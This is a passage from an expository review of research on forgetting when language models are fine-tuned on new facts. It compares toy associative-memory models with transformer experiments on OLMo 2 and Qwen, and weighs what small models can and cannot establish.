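At first γ_sh is positive because the shared direction helps select the right half, and this starts the shift. Once the predictions are in that half, γ_sh falls close to zero, but the shift keeps growing because γ_ind is still negative. When the individual parts begin to favour the right answers, γ_ind becomes positive, ds/dt changes sign and the shift shrinks.

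Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α γ_sh. The shift grows while γ_sh is positive and then stays at that level, because the equation no longer has the term that would reverse it. This explains why the old facts never recovered in that version of the memory.

With measured margins, a version of the equation that lets s and σ vary between facts predicted the size of the shift to within 1% of its range. This supports the explanation for the small memory, but it can't show that the same thing happens in a transformer.

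### Why recovery is incomplete

Both margins shrink towards zero as the memory learns the new facts, so the force that removes the shift fades before the shift is completely gone. The second matrix also comes to favour the new answers for every hidden vector, and normalisation does not reverse this. With the second matrix frozen during fine-tuning, recall of A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

The larger problem is erosion. Each old key also has small, random overlaps with the individual parts of the new keys, and each overlap lets a little of one new fact's error through. The resulting changes differ from one old fact to another. Unlike the common shift, they contain no term that pulls them back, so they build up for as long as the new facts produce errors.

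Preventing the collapse does little to preserve the old facts in the long run. When the researchers removed the part of every training step that acts on μ, recall of A no longer collapsed, and the memory still learned the new facts. But after 5,000 steps it recalled 45% of A, compared with 51% after ordinary training.

Replay had a similar limitation. The researchers added a few old facts to every batch and tested the memory on the old facts they left out. When they replayed 16 of the 128 facts, recall of the others fell to a low of 50% instead of 17%, because the replayed facts opposed the common shift. Final recall of the others improved only from 54% to 62%. Replaying one fact can do little to stop the erosion of another, because each is damaged differently.

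This may help explain why replay kept accuracy so high in Zucchet and colleagues' language model. Their replay covered all the people from the earlier training, so it could both counteract any shared shift and repair individual facts directly.

### Removing the shift from trained transformers

Palit and colleagues tested the explanation in their transformers by correcting the scores. For each attribute, they averaged the change in the scores over all the facts in A and subtracted this average from each fact's scores. The correction for universities was the same for everyone, so it could not reveal where any particular person had studied.

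In the attention-only transformer, the correction removed the collapse and left only a slow decline. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, it raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. This is good evidence that the collapse required the common shift.

When the researchers kept only the shared part of the change, recall still collapsed and recovered, but it did not fall quite as far as in the trained model. The shared shift brought many old answers close to losing, and the changes specific to each fact made them lose. These changes accounted for more of the drop in the transformer with feed-forward layers, but without the shift they did not cause a collapse in either model.

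The explanation also predicts that the start of recovery depends on how well the model has learned the new facts, not on the number of steps. Across several learning rates and batch sizes, the attention-only model reached its lowest recall of the old facts anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but it had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point.

That range changes with the number of new people. With 125 instead of 500, the old facts began to return only after the model had learned 89% of the new ones. In the normalised memory, the shift peaked when γ_ind became positive, whatever the number of new facts. Accuracy at that moment varied with the number of facts, so accuracy is only a rough guide to γ_ind.

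A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, halving the rate left only a shallow dip. The equations can't explain this, because they treat training as a continuous process in which the learning rate changes only the speed. Marek and colleagues also observed extra forgetting at high learning rates. The deeper collapse suggests that some of this forgetting may hide knowledge rather than erase it, in which case further training could uncover it.

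### New facts in OLMo 2

The transformers were designed to meet the conditions for a collapse. To see what happens in an ordinary pretrained model, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts from CounterFact, a dataset covering subjects such as manufacturers and citizenship.

In one run, the model learned randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages for 250 invented people. In the other, it learned 1,415 facts it had not known about the manufacturers of real products. None of the new answers began with the same token as an answer to a tracked old fact, so the new answers occupied a separate region, like the answers in B's half.

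Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%, even though the training included no old facts. Before fine-tuning, the model had often ranked the right answer above the other possible answers but below a continuation that wasn't an answer at all. The new documents always had an answer at that position, so the model learned to give one.

Recall of the old facts then fell in both runs. For the invented people, it collapsed before the model had learned many of the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and later eroded. With 1,000 invented people, the collapse was deeper and lasted longer, as expected from the 1/n weight on each fact's own error. For the real products, recall of the old facts did not recover at all.

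Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a subject reveals about its answer. The invented people's names reveal nothing about their employers, but a car model's name suggests that its manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared direction continues to help after the predictions have reached the right region. In the equation, γ_sh then stays positive, and the shift settles at s = σ γ_sh/γ_ind instead of close to zero. For example, if γ_sh is half of γ_ind, the shift stops shrinking when it is half as long as the individual part.

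This is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the two sets also differ in other ways. For instance, the products have real names, and the model learned them much faster. A better test would shuffle the manufacturers among the same products. This would keep the names and answers but remove the connection between them, so the old facts should recover.

### Removing one direction from each update

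The old facts in OLMo appear in many different prompts, so there is no single set of scores to average. Palit and colleagues therefore edited the weights. For each of the model's 112 attention and feed-forward matrices, they took the total change from fine-tuning, split it into rank-one pieces with a singular value decomposition, and removed the largest piece. That piece should contain the common shift, because all the new facts contribute to the shift.

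As a control, they removed a random rank-one matrix of the same size instead. In the table, "edited" means that they removed the largest piece:

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, edited | Old facts, random control | New facts, as trained | New facts, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
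| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

By step 400, training on the invented people had lowered recall by 49 points, and the edit restored 32 of them. For the real products, it restored 24 of the 32 points lost. So most of the old facts that the model could no longer produce were still stored, even in the run where recall never recovered on its own.

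The edit also removed much of what the model had learned about the new facts, so it might have only returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared the edited model with the unedited one at the point where both knew the same share of the new facts. For the real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model recalled 73%. When both knew 66%, the difference was smaller, at 79% to 72%. The edit worked better than stopping training early, but it is more useful for diagnosis than for adding knowledge to a model.

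The random control is less informative because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with the vectors the model processes. Removing it should therefore have little effect, whatever the cause of the forgetting. Removing the second-largest piece, or shrinking the whole change by the same amount, would be a stricter comparison.

It is also unclear how much of the restored recall came from removing the common shift. In the smaller transformers, the researchers could compare the edit's effect with the shift directly. At the lowest point of the collapse, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.97 in the model with feed-forward layers and 0.75 in the attention-only model. By step 1,200, these had fallen to 0.49 and 0.22. If the same happened in OLMo, the later edits may also have removed other kinds of interference.

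Palit and colleagues describe their small memory as deliberately extreme. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker with real data, though they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model.

### The 2025 collapse is still only partly explained

The common shift is an appealing explanation for the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues found in 2025. It accounts for why old facts disappeared before the model learned new ones, and why they sometimes partly recovered without replay.

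But one condition was missing, because the new people's answers in 2025 came from the same lists as the old people's. This corresponds to the 2026 run with answers from both halves, which produced only a slow decline. In the normalised memory, such answers still moved the old hidden vectors together almost as far, but pushed them only slightly towards either half.

A shift that favours no particular answer would still shrink the part of each vector that identifies the person, making the model less confident and raising its loss. But it would leave the ranking of the answers mostly unchanged, so it wouldn't easily explain the large drop in accuracy.

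The experiments also differed in size. The 2025 model stored facts about 64,000 people and was then trained on at least 1,000 new ones, while the 2026 transformers stored facts about 4,000 and were then trained on at most 500. Damage specific to each fact may have been much greater in the larger experiment. Repeating the 2025 runs and subtracting the average change in the scores would show how much of the collapse came from a common shift.

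### A slow loss caused by noise

A month after this work appeared, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, reported a similar pattern in which models lose behaviour quickly and stored knowledge slowly. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only some of its rules.

In the main experiment, the fine-tuning data left out half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences with the deleted rules, but they could still interpret those rules when they appeared earlier in a sequence. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The deleted rules did not return to the models' output because training continued to suppress them. In this respect, the experiment resembles OLMo's training on real products, where the shift remained useful.

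Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random variation between batches. Adam, the optimiser they used, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step. Over t steps, a weight moves about ηt if the changes all have the same sign, but only about η√t if the signs are random. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make a consistent change take three times as long and a random one nine times as long.

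The results at three learning rates fitted this prediction. The fast loss of behaviour took a time proportional to 1/η, and the slow loss of internal structure took a time proportional to 1/η². The slow loss continued at the same pace when the researchers changed the training objective so that it no longer lowered the probability of answers that were already unlikely.

They found the same order of events in a transformer trained on English and French text and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped producing French long before step 100, but its internal vectors for French began to deteriorate only after step 100. Adding French back to the training data restored the language immediately up to that step, but the model relearned it much less well when French was added later.

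In the normalised memory, by contrast, erosion comes from errors on particular new facts and slows as the memory learns them. Both explanations could be right in their own settings. The grammar provides new sequences in every batch, so the updates always contain some noise, whereas a memory that has learned 128 fixed facts has almost no errors left.

A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights could preserve the deleted rules in the grammar experiment. When Kaplan and colleagues tried a similar penalty in Qwen, it prevented only about three percentage points of recall loss, which suggests that accumulated noise was not the main cause of forgetting there. For the biography transformers, changing the learning rate would test the cause directly. If erosion takes three times as long at a third of the learning rate, it probably comes from consistent errors on the new facts, and if it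 takes nine times as long, noise is the better explanation.

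## What a toy model of forgetting can and cannot establish

Old facts are at risk in the toy network, the linear memory and the normalised memory whenever a new fact goes in. What this tells us about a language model depends on what the researchers did with each small model besides showing that it forgets. Four kinds of evidence are possible, and each supports a different claim:

1. A matching curve. The small model forgets in the same pattern as the language model, so its ingredients are enough to produce that pattern.
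2. A removal. Taking an ingredient out of the small model makes the pattern disappear, so the ingredient is necessary there.
3. A checked prediction. The small model implies something about language models that researchers then test in one.
4. An intervention. The small model suggests a way to prevent or reverse the forgetting, and it works in a language model.

The three models differ a lot in how much of this evidence they have:

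| Evidence | Toy network | Linear memory | Normalised memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching curve | Yes, judged by eye | No training runs, only a formula | Yes, including the recovery |
| Removal | None reported | By algebra: without key overlap there is no interference | Three ingredients, removed one at a time |
| Checked prediction | None reported | Forgetting follows name similarity, with one serious exception | Timing of the recovery, and when it fails to happen |
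| Intervention | None reported | Explains a remedy that already existed | Two, one of them tested in OLMo 2 |

### How much each kind of evidence is worth

A matching curve is weak evidence when many mechanisms could produce it. Zucchet and colleagues found the two sets of plots qualitatively similar, but they reported only one configuration of the toy network, so we don't know whether other sizes or learning rates would have matched as well. The normalised memory's match is more informative because a curve that falls, rises and falls again is harder to produce by accident.

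Zucchet and colleagues did not test the one prediction they drew from a linear memory, that crowding the keys makes hallucinations more common. They mention that progressively increasing the population hardly changed their measures of hallucination, which counts slightly against the prediction, but a fair test would compare models trained separately on different numbers of people.

We learn more from experiments that remove a suspected cause, but only about the small model. Palit and colleagues showed that the memory collapses and recovers only with shared keys, concentrated answers and normalisation. In transformers, they removed only the concentrated answers, by drawing the new answers from both halves of the vocabulary. They did not train a transformer with less similar keys or without normalisation, so something else in a transformer might bring the old facts back. Even in the small memory,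 they replaced normalisation only with a ReLU or with no nonlinearity. Another function that shrinks the individual part of a vector as the shared part grows might also produce a recovery.

Kaplan and colleagues present the linear memory to explain why overlap should matter, after experiments had shown that it does. The model's match with their four kinds of place name is therefore a fit to known results rather than a prediction. The formula also implies that a million random identifiers should do more damage than 10,000 name-like places, but their measurements show the opposite.

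Palit and colleagues describe several of their tests as checks on predictions from the small memory, though the order of presentation in a paper doesn't prove that the predictions came first. One prediction concerned when the old facts begin to return. In the transformer with feed-forward layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the low point in recall of the old facts from step 20 to step 56, but the model had always learned between 23% and 33% of the new facts by then.

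This fits the theory but tests it only indirectly, because the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for γ_ind, the margin that reverses the shift in their equation. Many other explanations would also link the recovery to how well the model has learned the new facts. Measuring the margin in the transformers would be a much stronger test and would need no new training if checkpoints were saved often enough.

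### When an intervention works for a different reason

Interventions give the best evidence of the four because they act on the language model itself. But a successful intervention supports the toy model only if it works by the same mechanism as in the toy model.

Kaplan and colleagues tested self-distillation, a remedy that came from Li and Hoiem's 2016 method for continual learning. In hindsight, the linear memory explains why penalising changes in the predictions works better than penalising changes in the weights. A remedy that followed more directly from the formula would reduce the overlap between the new update and the old keys. Meng and colleagues did something like this in 2022 when they edited single facts in GPT-2 XL with a key corrected for the layer's usual inputs. An intervention based on the linear memory has therefore succeeded, but in editing one fact rather than fine-tuning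 on thousands.

Palit and colleagues got the idea of removing the common shift from the normalised memory, and they did this successfully in the small transformers. Their edit to OLMo 2, which removed the largest rank-one piece of each weight update, is harder to interpret.

The same edit behaves differently in the small memory. At the bottom of the collapse, the largest piece of the update is almost perfectly aligned with the shared part of the keys (cosine 0.99). By step 200, the shift has receded, the cosine is 0.11 and the edit no longer helps. In OLMo, the edit still helped at step 400, after the model had learned most of the facts about the invented people. Perhaps the shift in OLMo had only partly receded, or the largest piece of its update also contained damage that the small memory doesn't have.

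There is some evidence that the largest piece contained more than a preference for the new answers. Fine-tuning raised OLMo's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text, and removing that piece brought the loss back close to its original value. A direction that hid facts by favouring the new answers might also disturb ordinary text, but so would a general drift towards the style of the fine-tuning documents. To separate the two, the researchers could fine-tune OLMo on documents in the same style that state facts it already gets right. If removing the largest piece restores just as much in that case, the style of the documents is probably the main cause.

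### McCloskey's objection

Two years after his experiments with Cohen, McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that a connectionist network is not a theory of the human ability it imitates, nor a simulation of a theory, nor even a demonstration of a particular theoretical point.

He reasoned that a theory has to specify how a system does something. A network that pronounces words as people do may contain hundreds of units and thousands of trained weights, and its designers may not know which of them matter or what they represent. The designers chose the architecture and the training data, but training produced the solution. If the network then makes humanlike errors, we have a second system whose behaviour needs explaining. We also can't tell from its success which of its features are essential and which are incidental.

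McCloskey thought networks were still useful, much as animal models are. Biologists can examine memory in sea slugs in ways that would be impossible in people, and the slug's simpler system may work in a similar way. But the slug is not a theory of human memory, and any theory that comes out of this work has to be stated separately and then tested in humans.

The 2025 toy network doesn't meet this standard. Zucchet and colleagues observed that it forgets, but they didn't report which layer caused the forgetting, how much the hidden vectors overlapped or whether the old answers survived in the weights. They based their conclusion about feed-forward memories on the network's lack of attention, not on an account of how it forgets.

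The linear memory, by contrast, is a theory from the start. It has four or five quantities and a formula that connects them, so McCloskey's complaint about uninterpretable networks doesn't apply. Kaplan and colleagues report no simulation of it. The difficulty is that the formula may not describe Qwen, whose keys move during training and whose new facts share answers.

Palit and colleagues used the normalised memory as McCloskey recommended. They built a small system with the behaviour they wanted to understand, removed parts of it, wrote an equation for the size of the shift, and then looked for the same shift in transformers. Their theory is the equation, which they developed using the small memory.

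McCloskey was writing about human minds, though, and his comparison to animal models is weaker when the system to be explained is also a neural network. Researchers can already freeze a language model's layers, reset its weights and retrain it from any point, so they have less need of a simpler substitute. The best evidence that changes to feed-forward layers are enough to cause forgetting came from freezing parts of Qwen, without using a toy model.

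A small model still takes much less computing to study. In Zucchet and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the runs without replay took 17 hours of computing to train and 95 to evaluate, with one run per setting. Palit and colleagues averaged most of their simulations of the small memory over ten runs. The small memory is also simple enough to allow an equation for forgetting, which nobody has for a whole transformer.

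### Possible and actual explanations

Philosophers of science have defended simple models against similar complaints. In *Understanding (with) Toy Models*, Alexander Reutlinger, Dominik Hangleiter and Stephan Hartmann (2018) argue that extremely simple and highly idealised models give scientists two kinds of understanding.

Some toy models are not based on a well-confirmed theory. One example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which residents move house if too few of their neighbours resemble them. Sharply divided neighbourhoods can emerge even when everyone would be content in a mixed one. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but not that any actual city became segregated this way. Reutlinger and colleagues say the model provides "how-possibly understanding".

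Other toy models are special cases of a well-confirmed theory. A model of one planet orbiting the sun leaves out every other planet, but we can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how large an error this causes. Such a model can provide how-actually understanding if the theory justifies the simplifications. In both cases, the scientist also has to grasp the explanation, so a model that produces the right output isn't enough.

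Toy models of forgetting have something like a background theory, since the rules of gradient descent apply to a transformer as well as to a small associative memory. In both, key overlap determines how strongly a plain gradient step on one matrix affects an old input. But researchers have to measure which matrix matters most in a transformer, and how much error comes from ignoring the movement of the keys, because neither follows from the mathematics.

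The toy network of 2025 therefore offers at most a possible explanation. We have known since the 1980s that a feed-forward memory could lose old facts in this way. The linear memory has more support, because the update it describes is real. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the keys moved, but the resulting error in their forgetting formula is unknown.

The normalised memory comes close to explaining what happened in the small transformers of 2026. Palit and colleagues found the shift it implies, and recall returned when they removed it. The case is weaker for OLMo, because the edit may have removed other things too. The common shift is only a possible explanation for the 2025 collapse, since nobody has looked for it in that model.

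A toy model can be valuable for showing how an effect could arise. Before the normalised memory, it was hard to see how training only on new people could bring back facts about old ones. This one example is enough to show that recovery does not require replaying the old facts, even if real models sometimes recover for other reasons.

### What the small models leave out

All three models omit features of a language model, and some of the omissions limit what they could show even in principle:

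| Feature | Toy network | Linear memory | Normalised memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Paraphrase | One key per fact | One key per subject | One key per fact |
| Several relations | Name and question merged into one random key | One answer per subject | One shared part, which can stand for one question |
| Learned keys | Inputs fixed, hidden vectors learned | Fixed | Inputs fixed, hidden vectors learned |
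| Load compared with the 2025 transformer | 14 to 19 times as high | Not specified | About two-thirds as high |

A model with a single key per fact can't reproduce O'Neill and colleagues' finding that varied wording in later facts protects earlier ones. We could easily give each fact in the normalised memory several keys, each combining the same individual part with a different part for the wording. If varied wording reduced forgetting in this model too, we would have a simple explanation of the result.

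Storing several relations for the same subject is a problem for the linear memory in particular. If the memory links Zhu's key to both Rotterdam and Shanghai, a query with that key returns both cities at equal strength.

In the normalised memory, one could give each relation its own shared vector. Training on new people's employers would shift the memory's outputs for the employers of all the people it had already learned, but leave its outputs for their universities mostly unchanged unless the two relations' vectors overlap. One could test this directly on the synthetic biographies by fine-tuning on a single attribute and measuring recall of the other five. Zucchet and colleagues had already suggested studying how independent topics affect the early collapse.

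### Does it matter what the new answers are?

The studies of 2025 and 2026 also seem to contradict one another in three places. One is whether forgetting depends on the answers to the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues found almost the same forgetting whether they paired new places with real countries, invented countries or random labels, but Palit and colleagues found that the location of the new answers determines whether old facts collapse.

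These experiments varied different things. Real countries were spread about evenly over the places in Kaplan and colleagues' data, which is like drawing new answers from both halves of the vocabulary. Random labels are answers that no old fact uses, like new answers drawn only from the half that old facts don't use. If the common-shift theory is right, labels should cause a much deeper collapse than real countries, but the measured difference was only three points with name-like places and zero with identifiers.

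The timing of the measurements could explain part of this. At Kaplan and colleagues' usual batch size of 16, one pass through a million new facts takes more than 60,000 steps. If their figures describe accuracy after the model had learned the new facts, they might not show a collapse that had already reversed. But timing can't easily explain all of it, because recovery is incomplete. In the 2026 transformer with feed-forward layers, accuracy on old facts was still about 20 points lower after about 1,000 steps when the new answers came from one half.

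Known places in the training data may also have limited the shift, as replay did in the normalised memory. But if the number of known facts stayed at 8,000, as in the main experiments, they would make up less than 1% of the data in the runs with a million new places. It isn't clear that so little replay would be enough.

A third possibility is that, with a million name-like places, the damage specific to each fact was already so great that any shift added little. That wouldn't explain the result for identifiers, where much more forgetting was still possible.

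One could settle the matter by fine-tuning Qwen on new places, without any known ones, and comparing three sets of answers: all real countries, half of them, and random labels. The half set keeps the answers familiar but concentrates them on fewer countries, and its effect should be tested on places whose countries are in the other half. Recall should be measured every few steps, and both the lowest and the final value should be reported. If the lowest value depends on the answers and the final value mainly on the names, each paper is right about a different stage. If the answers make no difference even at the lowest point, the common shift probably matters little in Qwen.

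### Do old facts move together or apart?

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the vectors for old places change position relative to one another. Palit and colleagues found that old vectors move together at first.

Much of this disagreement comes from the measure, because a shift common to all the old vectors also changes the cosines between them, often by far more than the 0.07 in Qwen. In the normalised memory, the same measure would give at least 0.48 at the lowest point of the collapse, even though the differences between the vectors had barely changed.

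Kaplan and colleagues took their vectors from the middle of the network, at the last token of the place's name, while Palit and colleagues took theirs just before the answer scores, at the position where the model predicts the answer. A shift towards a group of answers should be easiest to see in Palit and colleagues' vectors, and may not exist at the name.

In the transformer with feed-forward layers, the changes specific to each fact became larger than the common shift after about 90 steps. One pass through 10,000 new places takes at least 625 steps, and Kaplan and colleagues followed their model for 100 passes. By the end of such a run, we expect the changes to be mostly specific to each fact, even if the old vectors first moved together.

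The early drift that they attribute to learning the question format may be a sign of that movement. Every question has the same format, so learning it could well move all the vectors in a common direction, which would do little harm when the answers are evenly spread.

A lasting common shift should make old and new vectors more alike, because both gain the same component, but in Qwen they became less alike. The shift may have receded by the time the vectors were compared, or the model may have learned to separate the two groups.

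To settle this, one could measure the average change and the individual changes separately every few steps during the first pass, at both the name and the answer position. Qwen would also allow a better intervention than OLMo did, because Kaplan and colleagues asked about every place with the same question. One could therefore subtract the average change from the scores, as in the small transformers, without editing any weights.

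### Why one collapse was fast and the other slow

The remaining conflict is the most relevant to the toy network. In a 2025 experiment, the answers for new people came from the same lists as those for old people, and old knowledge collapsed within a few hundred steps. In 2026, Palit and colleagues set up the same condition in a transformer of similar design, and old knowledge declined slowly.

The learning rate is an unlikely cause of the difference. Zucchet and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.00003, and the later study used a slightly higher peak of 0.0000375. The later study also used larger batches, so its model had been trained on more biographies of new people after the same number of steps. Feed-forward layers don't explain the difference either, since adding them made the 2026 transformer more resistant to forgetting.

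Some of the difference between the two papers' results may come from how they measure forgetting. The 2025 paper relies mainly on loss, which rises whenever the model becomes less confident, while the 2026 paper reports accuracy on the first token of each answer. However, accuracy also fell substantially in the 2025 paper, so this is at best a partial explanation.

The old facts differed more. The 2025 model was trained on about 32 biographies of each old person, and the 2026 model on about 1,024, judging by the published batch size and number of steps. Each old fact in the 2026 model also had a sixteenth as many neighbours. The extra training probably gave the right answers wider margins, and having fewer neighbours reduced crowding among the keys. The 2025 model was also trained on more new people, and both studies found that adding more new people causes more damage.

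The two small models differ in a similar way. The toy network draws its new answers from the same 30 as its old ones and loses many old pairs. The normalised memory forgets only gradually when old and new facts share answers, but it holds far fewer facts for its size. Each small model thus resembles the transformer it was built to explain, which is reassuring, but for the same reason we can't use either to determine which difference between the transformers matters.

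Three versions of the old training would help distinguish the main candidate explanations. The existing 2026 model was trained on about 1,000 biographies for each of 4,000 people. A second model could train on 100 biographies for each of the same 4,000 people (about 1,600 steps at the same batch size), and a third on 100 biographies for each of 64,000 people (25,000 steps). Each model would then train on 500 new people in one run and 4,000 in another, with answers from the shared lists.

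If the fast collapse appears in the second model, too little practice is the likely cause. If it appears only in the third, the size of the old population matters more. If it appears in every model trained on 4,000 new people and in none trained on 500, the number of new people is responsible. The same comparison would take far less time with the toy network, and the results would be a prediction if someone published them before training the transformers.
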